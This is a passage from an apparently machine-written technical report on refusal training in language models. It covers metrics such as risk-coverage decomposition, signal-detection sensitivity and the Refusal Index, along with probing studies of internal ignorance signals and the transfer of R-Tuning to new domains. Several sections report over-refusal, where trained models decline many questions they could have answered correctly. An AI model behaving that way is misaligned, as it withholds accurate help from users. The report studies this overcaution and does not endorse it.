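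Researchers disagree about which property matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment, because users need numbers they can take at face value. Yona and colleagues prefer to measure ranking. Ranking is the better test of self-knowledge as this report defines it. A developer can correct inflated numbers by rescaling them, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that this leaves AUROC unchanged as long as it preserves the order. But if a model reports 60% for every answer, rescaling cannot rank those answers.

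### Separating better answers from better refusals

When a trained model beats the original model's risk–coverage curve, Zhang and colleagues tell better answers from better refusals by counting errors. They start with the original model's wrong answers and subtract those that training corrected. They add the correct answers that training spoiled, and subtract the wrong answers that became refusals. Dividing what remains by the number of questions the trained model answers gives its risk:

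risk = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − ((1 − *c*)/*c*) × *G*_dis

- *c* is the trained model's coverage.
- *r*₀ is the original model's risk when it answers everything.
- *G*_ans measures answering ability. It is the number of corrected answers minus the number of spoiled ones, divided by the number of questions the trained model answers.
- *G*_dis measures distinguishing ability. It is the share of refused questions that the original model got wrong.

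In the example, *c* is 0.7 and *r*₀ is 0.4, so *r*₀/*c* is 0.571 and (1 − *c*)/*c* is 0.429. Neither refuser changes any answers, so *G*_ans is zero. For the random refuser, *G*_dis is 0.40, so the risk is 0.571 − 0.429 × 0.40 = 0.40. For the selective refuser, *G*_dis is 0.75, so the risk is 0.571 − 0.429 × 0.75 = 0.25.

A third version might still refuse by lottery but have learned the answers to 105 of the questions it used to get wrong. It would make 175 errors in 700 answers, giving it the same coverage and risk as the selective refuser. The formula distinguishes the two, because this version's *G*_ans is 105/700, or 0.15, and its *G*_dis is only 0.40, which gives a risk of 0.571 − 0.15 − 0.171 = 0.25. If a paper reported only coverage and risk, this model could appear to have learned its limits. Zhang and colleagues found that much of refusal training's apparent advantage was of this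 kind.

The two abilities also have separate effects when a program withholds answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compared models after removing the half of each model's answers with the lowest confidence. Accuracy rose more for models with more informative confidence scores (a rank correlation of 0.80), but final accuracy depended mainly on initial accuracy.

The baseline for *G*_dis is *r*₀, here 0.40, because a lottery would score that. The highest possible value depends on coverage. A model that refuses 500 questions when the original model got only 400 wrong can't score above 0.80. A more serious problem is that *G*_dis is based on the original model's answers. Suppose training taught the selective refuser the answers to 60 of the 225 questions it was right to refuse, but it went on refusing them. Only 165 of its 300 refusals (55%) would now prevent an error, but its *G*_dis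 would stay at 0.75 because the measure reflects only the limits the model had before training.

### Judgement and willingness

Psychologists have long had a way to separate these two things in people. In signal-detection theory, sensitivity is how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they need before they respond. Applied to refusals, a hit is refusing a question the model would get wrong, and a false alarm is refusing one it would get right. The standard formulas are

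sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. The random refuser has a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of 0.52. The selective refuser has a sensitivity of 1.31 and a criterion of 0.50. They are almost equally willing to refuse, and nearly all the difference between them is in judgement.

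Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this distinction in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when models choose to act. On a test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

They also showed that fine-tuning can change willingness alone. They asked models whether it was wise to use a particular object, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They shifted each model's internal activity towards acting, then trained the original model to imitate the shifted copy. In four models, this training changed the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct yes-or-no answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. These results concern decisions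 about acting, so they don't carry over directly to factual refusals. But they make the lower-bar hypothesis more plausible, because whether judgement improved depended on the training targets.

### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index is based directly on the definition of self-knowledge used here. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the model tends to refuse the questions it knows best.

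A single run shows whether the model refused a question, but not how likely it was to refuse or whether its answer would have been right. Pan and colleagues therefore run the test twice, first allowing the model to refuse and then prompting it to answer every question it refused. For the selective refuser, the second pass would add 75 correct and 225 wrong answers to the 525 correct and 175 wrong answers from the first.

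Pan and colleagues turn these four counts into a correlation by assuming that each question has two hidden scores, the model's readiness to refuse it and its difficulty. The model refuses when the first score passes one threshold and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates, here 30% and 40%, fix the thresholds. If the two scores follow a joint bell curve, only their correlation *ρ* remains unknown. They choose the *ρ* that makes the four counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(*ρ*/2). The resulting index is 0 for the random refuser and about 0.67 for the selective refuser, whose *ρ* is about 0.69. If the selective refuser also declined the 300 middle-confidence questions, its refusal rate would double, but the index would rise only to about 0.74.

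Pan and colleagues tested this stability on SimpleQA with four prompts that asked for different degrees of caution. For each of five models, they calculated each score's coefficient of variation across the prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The average was 0.39 for the refusal rate, 0.22 for a score that combines overall accuracy with accuracy on answered questions, and 0.09 for the Refusal Index. The prompts therefore changed how often the models refused much more than they changed which questions the models tended to refuse. The Refusal Index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, at 0.23, but that model's refusal rate also varied the most.

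The index also ranks models quite differently than accuracy does. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of the SimpleQA questions and answered only 2% correctly, but its index was 0.52. GPT-4.1 refused 6% and answered 34% correctly, with an index of 0.28. Across the 16 models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. A model's developer predicted its index better than its accuracy did, and Claude models scored highest. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones.

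The bell-curve assumption fitted the data best on average among four alternatives, though the others sometimes did better on particular models and prompts. The index needs about 25% more questions than simpler scores to reach the same stability.

The forced answers are a bigger concern when the index is used on refusal-trained models. If a model refuses again in the second pass, Pan and colleagues count this as a wrong answer. They report that most models rarely do so, but a model trained to refuse might do so more often. Suppose the random refuser refused 100 of the 300 questions it had refused before and got 80 of the other 200 wrong. The test would record 180 errors among 300 refusals, or 60%, compared with 40% among the questions it answered, and random refusals would be mistaken for self-knowledge. Models trained to append "I am unsure" avoid this problem because they always give an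 answer first.

Pan and colleagues varied the prompts but did not change the models' weights. Their results suggest that asking a model to be cautious mostly lowers its bar for refusing. Refusal training could still change the order in which a model refuses questions, and measuring the index before and after training would help show whether it does. A higher index after training would be evidence against the lower-bar hypothesis, but it would fit both the question-difficulty and self-knowledge hypotheses.

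## Is there a signal of ignorance inside the model that training could use?

The self-knowledge hypothesis leaves open whether training builds a sense of ignorance or only connects an existing signal to the words "I don't know". Connecting an existing signal is much easier, and a few thousand examples might be enough. But the model could then avoid only the errors that the signal already detects.

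### Asking a model about its own answers

Some of the early evidence for such a signal comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues. They worked mainly with pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights that had not been fine-tuned as assistants. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "(A)". The test changes no weights, so any information it brings out was already in the model.

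With 20 solved examples in the prompt, answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Without the examples, P(True) usually stayed close to 50%. The examples mostly improved calibration and did less to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. Models also judged their own answers less accurately than answers from smaller models, probably because a model's own mistakes are ones it already rates as likely.

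P(IK), short for "I know", is a prediction made before the model has written any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. A question with 20 correct samples appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", much as in Yang and colleagues' Multisample method. They then tested the 52-billion-weight model on other tasks:

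| Test | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| LAMBADA (the missing last word of a passage) | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Training on trivia carried over to every other task, but often weakly. On LAMBADA the model gave low scores to nearly everything.

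P(IK) also depended on the text supplied with the question. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. If the model had only learned to spot obscure questions, the article should not have changed P(IK). On mathematics problems, hints taken from unrelated problems lowered P(IK), which suggests the model had not simply learned that any extra text helps.

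P(IK) is weaker evidence than P(True) that the model already had a signal of ignorance, because Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to produce P(IK). Some of what P(IK) measures may have come from that training.

### Reading a model without changing it

A probe avoids this problem. It is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal states of a model whose weights stay fixed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They recorded each model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers, just after it had read a question and before it wrote anything. They averaged the states for questions the model went on to answer correctly, and did the same for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

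score = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* ÷ |*w*|, where *w* = *μ*_right − *μ*_wrong

Here *h* is the internal state for the new question and *μ* is the midpoint between the two averages. This calculation is too simple to add much information about which questions are hard, so most of that information must already be in the state. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a usable direction.

The direction found on trivia also worked on other factual questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.77 on Olympic medals and 0.71 on birth years. On GSM8K it did no better than guessing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested a classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text. The classifier did better than the direction on trivia for five of the six models, but the direction did better on the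 other three factual datasets for every model, except one on Olympic medals. The internal states therefore contained information that transferred better than the question's wording did, but this does not show whether that information was about the particular model or only about how hard the question was.

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed for an answer. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below those of questions the models answered incorrectly. So the probe was measuring something close to what already determined when the models refused. But some wrong answers had very high scores. For example, one of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring errors was giving the birth year of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, as 1892 instead of 1882.

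*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly reports that probes trained on simple statements could filter out false answers from several that a model had sampled. The signal can be harder to read in models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tried to predict when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would succeed at its highest reasoning setting. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a nonlinear probe reached 0.76.

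A developer could use a probe's score to withhold answers without any refusal training. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate programs trained to rebuild each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The training penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many directions at once:

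loss = |*x* − copy of *x*|² + *λ* × (number of directions in use)

The directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name. To find features related to ignorance, Ferrando and colleagues asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on almost all the known names or almost all the unknown ones in all four categories.

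They found both kinds, mainly in the middle layers. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and an invented song, "Turquoise Submarine".

They then added a multiple of the unknown-name feature to the internal state of the model's chat version while it read questions about unfamiliar names. It refused almost all of them, and the same change could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. These changes were large, about twice the normal size of the internal state. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a less drastic test, they altered the 2B model's weights so that no part of it could write to the unknown-name feature, and its refusals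 fell sharply.

Other researchers had trained the autoencoders on the base model, which had not been through the fine-tuning that taught the chat model to refuse. The same features still controlled the chat model's refusals, so Ferrando and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had probably repurposed an existing mechanism. This is the most direct evidence that refusal training connects an existing signal to refusal rather than creating a new one. But the connection was incomplete. When they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, it still leaned towards "yes", and adding the features changed this only slightly.

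Refusal seems to be the default in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote refusal are active whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but refuses when asked which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. This goes wrong when the name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the features for familiar names were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model refuse.

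### What graded examples add

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, take a less favorable view of what models can do without training. They tested open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, after removing the answer options. They prompted the models for confidence scores, for example by asking for a percentage. Even the best prompted model was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the weakest model they had trained to do so.

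The training used about 20,000 answers graded right or wrong. One version trained a probe on a frozen model, and the others also made small changes to the model's weights. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open questions required changing the weights. A thousand graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000. The training data contained almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the confidence scores worked about as well there as in other subjects.

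Kapoor and colleagues also tested what a model learns from the graded examples. They kept each "right" or "wrong" label but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option, so that only the question could help predict the label. A model trained on these altered examples did about as well as the frozen probe, but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. The model trained on the real answers had therefore learned partly which questions tend to be answered wrongly, and partly whether an answer fits the question.

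These results conflict less with the idea of an existing signal than the paper's title suggests. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model which of its facts are wrong across dozens of subjects, so the training must draw heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Their probe also read only the model's last layer, which may explain part of the difference, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues usually found the signal strongest somewhere between the middle layer and the last. Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer questions and another to judge the answers, whereas a refusal-trained model must do both with one set.

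### Errors about familiar subjects

The signal in most of these experiments could just measure familiarity. An unfamiliar name is a good reason for doubt, but the model got A. A. Milne's birth year wrong even though his name is familiar. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tests how well internal signals detect errors of this sort.

They distinguish two kinds of error by where the wrong answer comes from. An unassociated error is a plausible guess about something the model has learned nothing about. For example, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". An associated error comes from a real link that the model has learned. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because "Obama" and "Chicago"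 often appear together in its training text.

To sort the errors, they blocked the model's later words from drawing on the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If *P* is the set of probabilities for the next word before blocking and *Q* is the set afterwards, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

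The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if the two sets of predictions do not overlap. Suppose that blocking Obama's name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.28. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name only cuts "Portland" from 10% to 8%, it is less than 0.001. Cheang and colleagues labelled errors as associated if their divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

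They had LLaMA-3-8B complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. It got 3,506 right and made 7,381 unassociated and 1,406 associated errors. They then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers:

| What the detector uses | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state at the last word | 0.93 | 0.69 |
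| Internal state at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention paid to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, even though they require no access to the model. So on those errors, the probes may mostly have been measuring how obscure the person is. On associated errors, page views and answer probability were no better than guessing. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agreed did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 on unassociated errors. A model that has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago will tend to repeat it across samples, so its answers can agree even when they are wrong.

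The internal states suggest why. When a model has learned little about a name, little information passes from the name to the end of the sentence, so the final state mostly reflects wording shared by all such sentences. These final states cluster together, which makes them easy for a classifier to identify. For correct answers and associated errors, information about the particular person reaches the end of the sentence and spreads the final states apart, in much the same way whether the answer is true or false.

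Associated errors made up only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's mistakes, but they were more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by page views. In the least-viewed group, 94% of completions were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so nearly three in ten errors were associated. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors could make up well over 16% of the mistakes they see.

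### Refusal training on each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether refusal training could do better than the detectors. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and another to refuse 1,000 that had produced associated errors. Both copies also trained on 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly, with its original answers as targets. The researchers tested the copies on 200 new questions of each type.

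The copy trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of the new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those the original model had answered correctly. Its sensitivity (d′ in signal-detection theory) was about 1.45 for telling unassociated errors from correct answers and −0.04 for telling associated errors from correct answers. It had learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar people, along with a fair number it could have answered, but it was no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated errors than questions the original model had answered correctly.

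The copy trained to refuse associated errors still refused only 33% of new ones, and 23.5% of unassociated errors. So the absence of associated errors from the training data doesn't fully explain the poor result for them. Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that these errors share no pattern in the internal states that training could pick up.

This is a rough calculation, but if the refusal rates from training on unassociated errors held for all 12,293 sentences and the model's other answers stayed the same, risk would fall from 71% to 49%. Associated errors, which are about people the model has learned a lot about, would make up 43% of the remaining mistakes, up from 16%, because the training would remove most of the others.

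This suggests that refusal training can use a signal that a question is unfamiliar, which is different from a signal that the answer is wrong. Questions like Kalai's birthday are unfamiliar to the model and it gets them wrong, but it also makes confident errors, like the one about Santa Anna, on questions that seem familiar. Better sorting of the training questions would help only if the model's internal states distinguished such errors from correct answers.

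The experiment tested only two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which gave similar results, and used only sentence-completion questions about four kinds of fact. With 200 test questions per type, differences of a few percentage points don't mean much. The sorting rule also produces part of the result. Because the cut-off is the average for correct answers, every associated error depends on the person's name more than a typical correct answer does, while errors that depend on it moderately count as unassociated. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors and correct answers should therefore show similar attention patterns. They point out that changing parts of the internal state not used for sorting also affected the two groups in similar ways.

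The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors is poor but clearly better than guessing, and larger models or more varied training might make more use of the signal. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports that models encode whether an answer is true in two ways, one tied to the question and the other to the answer, which suggests that the signal is more than a single sense of familiarity. The question-based signal dominates where the model knows a subject well, and the answer-based signal is more common where it does not. Refusal training might be able to use the question-based signal if it also marks false answers about well-known people, but testing that would require sorting the errors by association, as Cheang and colleagues did.

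## Does the trained refusal carry over to new datasets and prompts?

In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, refusals carried over poorly from one kind of error to another, even though all the questions had the same form. A useful model would also have to refuse sensibly on subjects, question formats and instructions that its training did not include. Zhang and colleagues, who developed R-Tuning, made the best-known claim that models can learn to do this.

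Zhang and colleagues tested transfer both within and between datasets. They trained models on 15 of the 31 domains in ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on the other 16. They split the subjects of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, in the same way. They also trained models on five datasets at once and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. In most of these tests, models that had learned to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" were better at ranking their correct answers above their wrong ones than models with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions. A variant of the method also produced better-calibrated confidence. On this basis, they called refusal a "meta-skill" that is independent of the task and becomes stronger after training on several tasks.

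### Average precision on new subjects

Their main score is average precision. To calculate it, sort a model's answers from most to least confident and move a threshold down the list. At each step, precision is the share of answers above the threshold that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct answers that lie above it:

average precision = Σ (increase in recall at each step) × (precision at that step)

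| Test | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, new domains: R-Tuning | 69.4% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| ParaRel, new domains: ordinary fine-tuning | 68.4% | 78.1% | 64.1% |
| MMLU, new subjects: R-Tuning | 24.8% | 68.7% | 77.4% |
| MMLU, new subjects: ordinary fine-tuning | 26.1% | 66.4% | 67.4% |
| HaluEval: R-Tuning | 73.9% | 77.2% | 80.4% |
| HaluEval: ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 76.2% | 75.7% |

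R-Tuning is ahead in seven of the nine comparisons, but by more than five points in only two, both with the 13B model. One of these is on ParaRel, where most of the lead comes from a drop in the score of the model given ordinary fine-tuning. That model's average precision was 78.1% at 7B but 64.1% at 13B, although accuracy was about the same at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to poor calibration, but chance variation in a single training run could also explain it.

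Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right. The model in the earlier example got 60% of 1,000 questions right, with answers in three confidence groups and an AUROC of 0.81. Its average precision is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.75 + 0.125 × 0.6, or about 82%. A model that got 90% of the questions right and assigned confidence at random would score about 90%, with an AUROC of 0.5. R-Tuning sometimes changed accuracy. In the new ParaRel domains, the 13B model got 48% of questions right after training with labels sorted by entropy, compared with 41% after ordinary fine-tuning. A higher average precision can therefore reflect more correct answers, better ranking or both.

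HaluEval looks like the hardest test, since the models had trained on none of its questions. R-Tuning's lead there was 1 to 5 points, compared with 10 to 16 points on HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets. But both datasets supply a passage with each question. One HaluEval question asks whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles, and comes with a text about Stark. A model's doubt about its answer to such a question depends partly on reading the passage, so the result is weaker evidence of whether a model can recognise gaps in its memory. The result also doesn't show that training on more datasets helped, because Zhang and colleagues did not use HaluEval to test models trained on a single dataset.

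### What the models gave up in new domains

We can check this more directly with the version of R-Tuning that replaces uncertain answers with refusals. For each trained model, Zhang and colleagues report how many questions it answered and how often the original model answered those same questions correctly. We can use these figures to work out which of the original model's answers the trained model replaced with refusals.

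LLaMA-7B, for example, answered 28.07% of the questions from new ParaRel domains. The original model had been right on 63.09% of those, and on 34.44% of all the questions. The trained model therefore kept 0.2807 × 0.6309, or 17.7% of all questions, that the original model had got right. It refused the other 16.7%, which is almost half of the original model's correct answers. The same calculation for all three models gives:

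| Model | ParaRel domains | Original errors it refused | Original correct answers it refused | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | same as in training | 80% | 12% | 2.02 |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | new | 69% | 37% | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-7B | same as in training | 80% | 16% | 1.86 |
| LLaMA-7B | new | 84% | 49% | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-13B | same as in training | 84% | 17% | 1.95 |
| LLaMA-13B | new | 86% | 40% | 1.33 |

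In the new domains, sensitivity fell by between a third and three-fifths but stayed above zero, the value that random refusal would give, so some of the trained judgement carried over. The two larger models still refused most of the questions that the original model had answered wrongly, but they also refused far more questions that it had answered correctly than they had before the change of domain.

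The question-difficulty hypothesis could explain this loss. If a model had often been wrong about where people died but seldom about where companies have their headquarters, refusing questions about deaths would work well in the training domains but not help elsewhere. Errors in the new domains may also have been harder for any method to detect. Knowing how well the original models' own confidence would have done on both sets would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this.

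On MMLU, sensitivity hardly dropped from old subjects to new ones, but it was already low on the old ones. LLaMA-7B scored about 0.4 on both and refused 87% of the questions on new subjects. LLaMA-13B scored 0.64 on old subjects and 0.74 on new ones.

### Is learned confidence better than measured confidence?

Zhang and colleagues also claim, to their surprise, that learning uncertainty during training works better than measuring it when the model is in use. To measure it, they had a model with ordinary fine-tuning answer each question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as its confidence. The model trained on entropy-sorted labels had higher average precision in all 12 comparisons. In the new ParaRel domains, LLaMA-7B's average precision was 76.4% with learned confidence and 72.1% with measured confidence. The accuracies were almost the same, at 43% and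 42%, so better answers can explain little of the gap.

But agreement among ten samples is a coarse measure that produces many ties. When Zhang and colleagues instead ranked the ordinary 7B model's answers by their probability, it scored 78.1% on the same questions, more than the trained model. Learned confidence was clearly better at 13B, where the trained model's 80.9% exceeded both alternatives. So the claim holds against sample agreement, but against answer probability it holds only for the 13B model.

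The learned score combines the probability of "I am sure" with the probability of the answer. Zhang and colleagues used the trained models' "I am sure" to rank the ordinary models' answers. In the new ParaRel domains, this gave an average precision of 48% to 51%, compared with roughly 38% to 42% for random ranking. The trained models reached 72% to 81% when the combined score ranked their own answers. They may judge their own answers much better than another model's, as the self-knowledge hypothesis predicts. Or the ranking may come mostly from the answer's probability, which any language model has without refusal training. Ranking the trained models' own answers by "I am sure" alone would help show which explanation is right.

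Calibration improved in all 12 comparisons. For LLaMA-7B in the new ParaRel domains, the expected calibration error was 0.13 with learned confidence and 0.27 with measured confidence. However, learned confidence was not much more responsive to the change of domain. From the old domains to the new ones, the trained model's accuracy fell by 22 percentage points and its average confidence by 15, compared with 21 and 14 for the ordinary model. The trained model's confidence was lower to begin with, which brought it closer to the model's accuracy in both sets of domains. A developer could achieve that part of the improvement by rescaling the confidence scores.

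### Refusing questions that nobody can answer

*R-Tuning* reports its highest refusal rates on unanswerable questions. The models that append a statement of certainty refused 87% to 97% of the questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats, in the FalseQA dataset. They refused 96% to 99% of the questions about invented things in NEC and 91% to 97% of the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Models with ordinary fine-tuning refused between 1% and 35%, even though their prompts allowed them to refuse.

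Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions in SelfAware, FalseQA and NEC, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. They left out SelfAware's answerable questions, as well as the answerable counterparts in FalseQA and NEC that Becker and colleagues describe. High scores could therefore reflect over-refusal. The 3B model trained with replacement refused 99% of the unanswerable SelfAware questions, but it also refused 98% of the MMLU questions on new subjects. Refusing the MMLU questions was reasonable, because the original model had got a quarter of them right, about what guessing among four options would give. But since the model refused nearly everything there, its refusals on SelfAware are little evidence that it can tell which questions to refuse.

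Later researchers did count unnecessary refusals. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), R-Tuning made Qwen-2.5-7B refuse 19% of questions asked without supporting documents, up from 3%. About 72% of those refusals were justified, but they covered only 22% of the questions the model should have refused. These figures imply that random refusals would have been justified about 63% of the time, so the model chose which questions to refuse only slightly better than chance.

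### Trivia, scientific papers and exam questions

Yang and colleagues provide better evidence of transfer because they report both prudence (refusals among questions the model got wrong) and over-conservativeness (refusals among those it got right). They trained Llama 2 models on TriviaQA and tested them on Non-AmbigQA, a separate collection of 5,325 questions with unambiguous answers. If we treat the two scores as hit and false-alarm rates, we can calculate each model's approximate sensitivity on both datasets:

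| Method | TriviaQA: prudence, over-conservativeness | Sensitivity | Non-AmbigQA: prudence, over-conservativeness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 34%, 12.5% | 0.73 | 20%, 5% | 0.79 |
| Absolute | 48%, 10% | 1.23 | 31%, 10% | 0.80 |
| Confidence in percentages | 61%, 12% | 1.44 | 47%, 12% | 1.10 |
| Confidence in words | 59%, 11% | 1.47 | 51%, 14% | 1.13 |
| Multisample | 68%, 16% | 1.46 | 65%, 24% | 1.07 |

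Yang and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what they know and have not just learned a shortcut that works on TriviaQA. The sensitivities support this in part. On TriviaQA, the three methods that use the share of correct samples had about twice the sensitivity of the untrained model with a prompt. On Non-AmbigQA, their lead was less than half as large. The Absolute method, which trains on plain answers and plain refusals, no longer had a lead. It refused more often than the prompted model but was no better at choosing which questions to refuse. The prompted model's sensitivity did not fall on the new dataset, so known and unknown questions were probably no harder to tell apart there.

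Their other two new datasets gave much more impressive results. One contains 1,000 questions, all of the form "Who wrote the paper...?", about scientific papers from 2023 whose authors the model could not have known. The other contains 1,000 easy questions on 22 topics, which the model wrote itself and could answer. With confidence in percentages, the model refused 87% of the questions about papers and 5% of the easy ones. But the easy questions look nothing like the questions about papers, so the two sets can be told apart by their wording, without knowing what the model knows. A fairer test would have included questions about papers whose authors the model knew.

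Changing the format had a larger effect. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the Multisample model's prudence was 10% and its over-conservativeness 4%. Its sensitivity was 0.42, about the same as that of the untrained model with a prompt. Yang and colleagues then added 284 MMLU examples to the 8,000 trivia questions and trained again. Prudence rose to 79% and sensitivity to 0.94, but over-conservativeness rose to 45% and accuracy fell from 50% to 34%. A model that had learned a skill independent of the task should not have needed those examples. Since so few examples raised prudence so much, the model may already have had a usable signal of what it did not know and lacked only the habit of refusing multiple-choice questions.

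### Newer tests with answerable questions

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tests refusal on questions about the video game Minecraft, a subject far from ordinary trivia. It has 700 questions whose answers were in the game's wiki as of March 2025, and 300 about features that the wiki described only later. The 300 later questions have true answers, but the models could not have learned them. A search program supplied five passages from the older wiki with each question, and the models could also use their own knowledge.

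Two of the models were versions of Trust-Align, trained on pairs of better and worse replies to refuse whenever the supplied documents don't contain the answer. The smaller version, with 3 billion weights, refused 89% of the questions about later features, up from 36% before this training. But it also refused 395 of the 700 answerable questions, although the search program had found the right passage for 91% of them. Before refusal training, the model had scored 43% on those 395 questions and 49% on all 700, so the refused questions were only slightly harder for it than a random selection would have been. The larger version's results were similar.

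*Abstain-R1*, trained by rewarding justified refusals, did better. It refused 88% of the questions about later features and 27% of the answerable ones. Most of the increase in justified refusals came from its special prompt. The model it was trained from refused 36% of the later-feature questions under the standard prompt, but with the special prompt it refused 76% of them and 24% of the answerable ones. With the prompt held constant, training still raised sensitivity from 1.40 to 1.78, on a subject far from its training and with documents that its training had not included. Thakur and colleagues conclude that refusal training only moves models along the trade-off between the two kinds of question. They base this on a comparison with the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused just as many later-feature questions and attempted more of the answerable ones, although *Abstain-R1*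 did improve on the model it was trained from.

*Abstain-R1* also reports that the trained refusal carried over to a collection of questions not used in training. The model refused more of the unanswerable questions there than the model it was trained from, with almost no change in accuracy on the answerable ones. False refusals rose modestly on the part of the collection that covers lesser-known facts.

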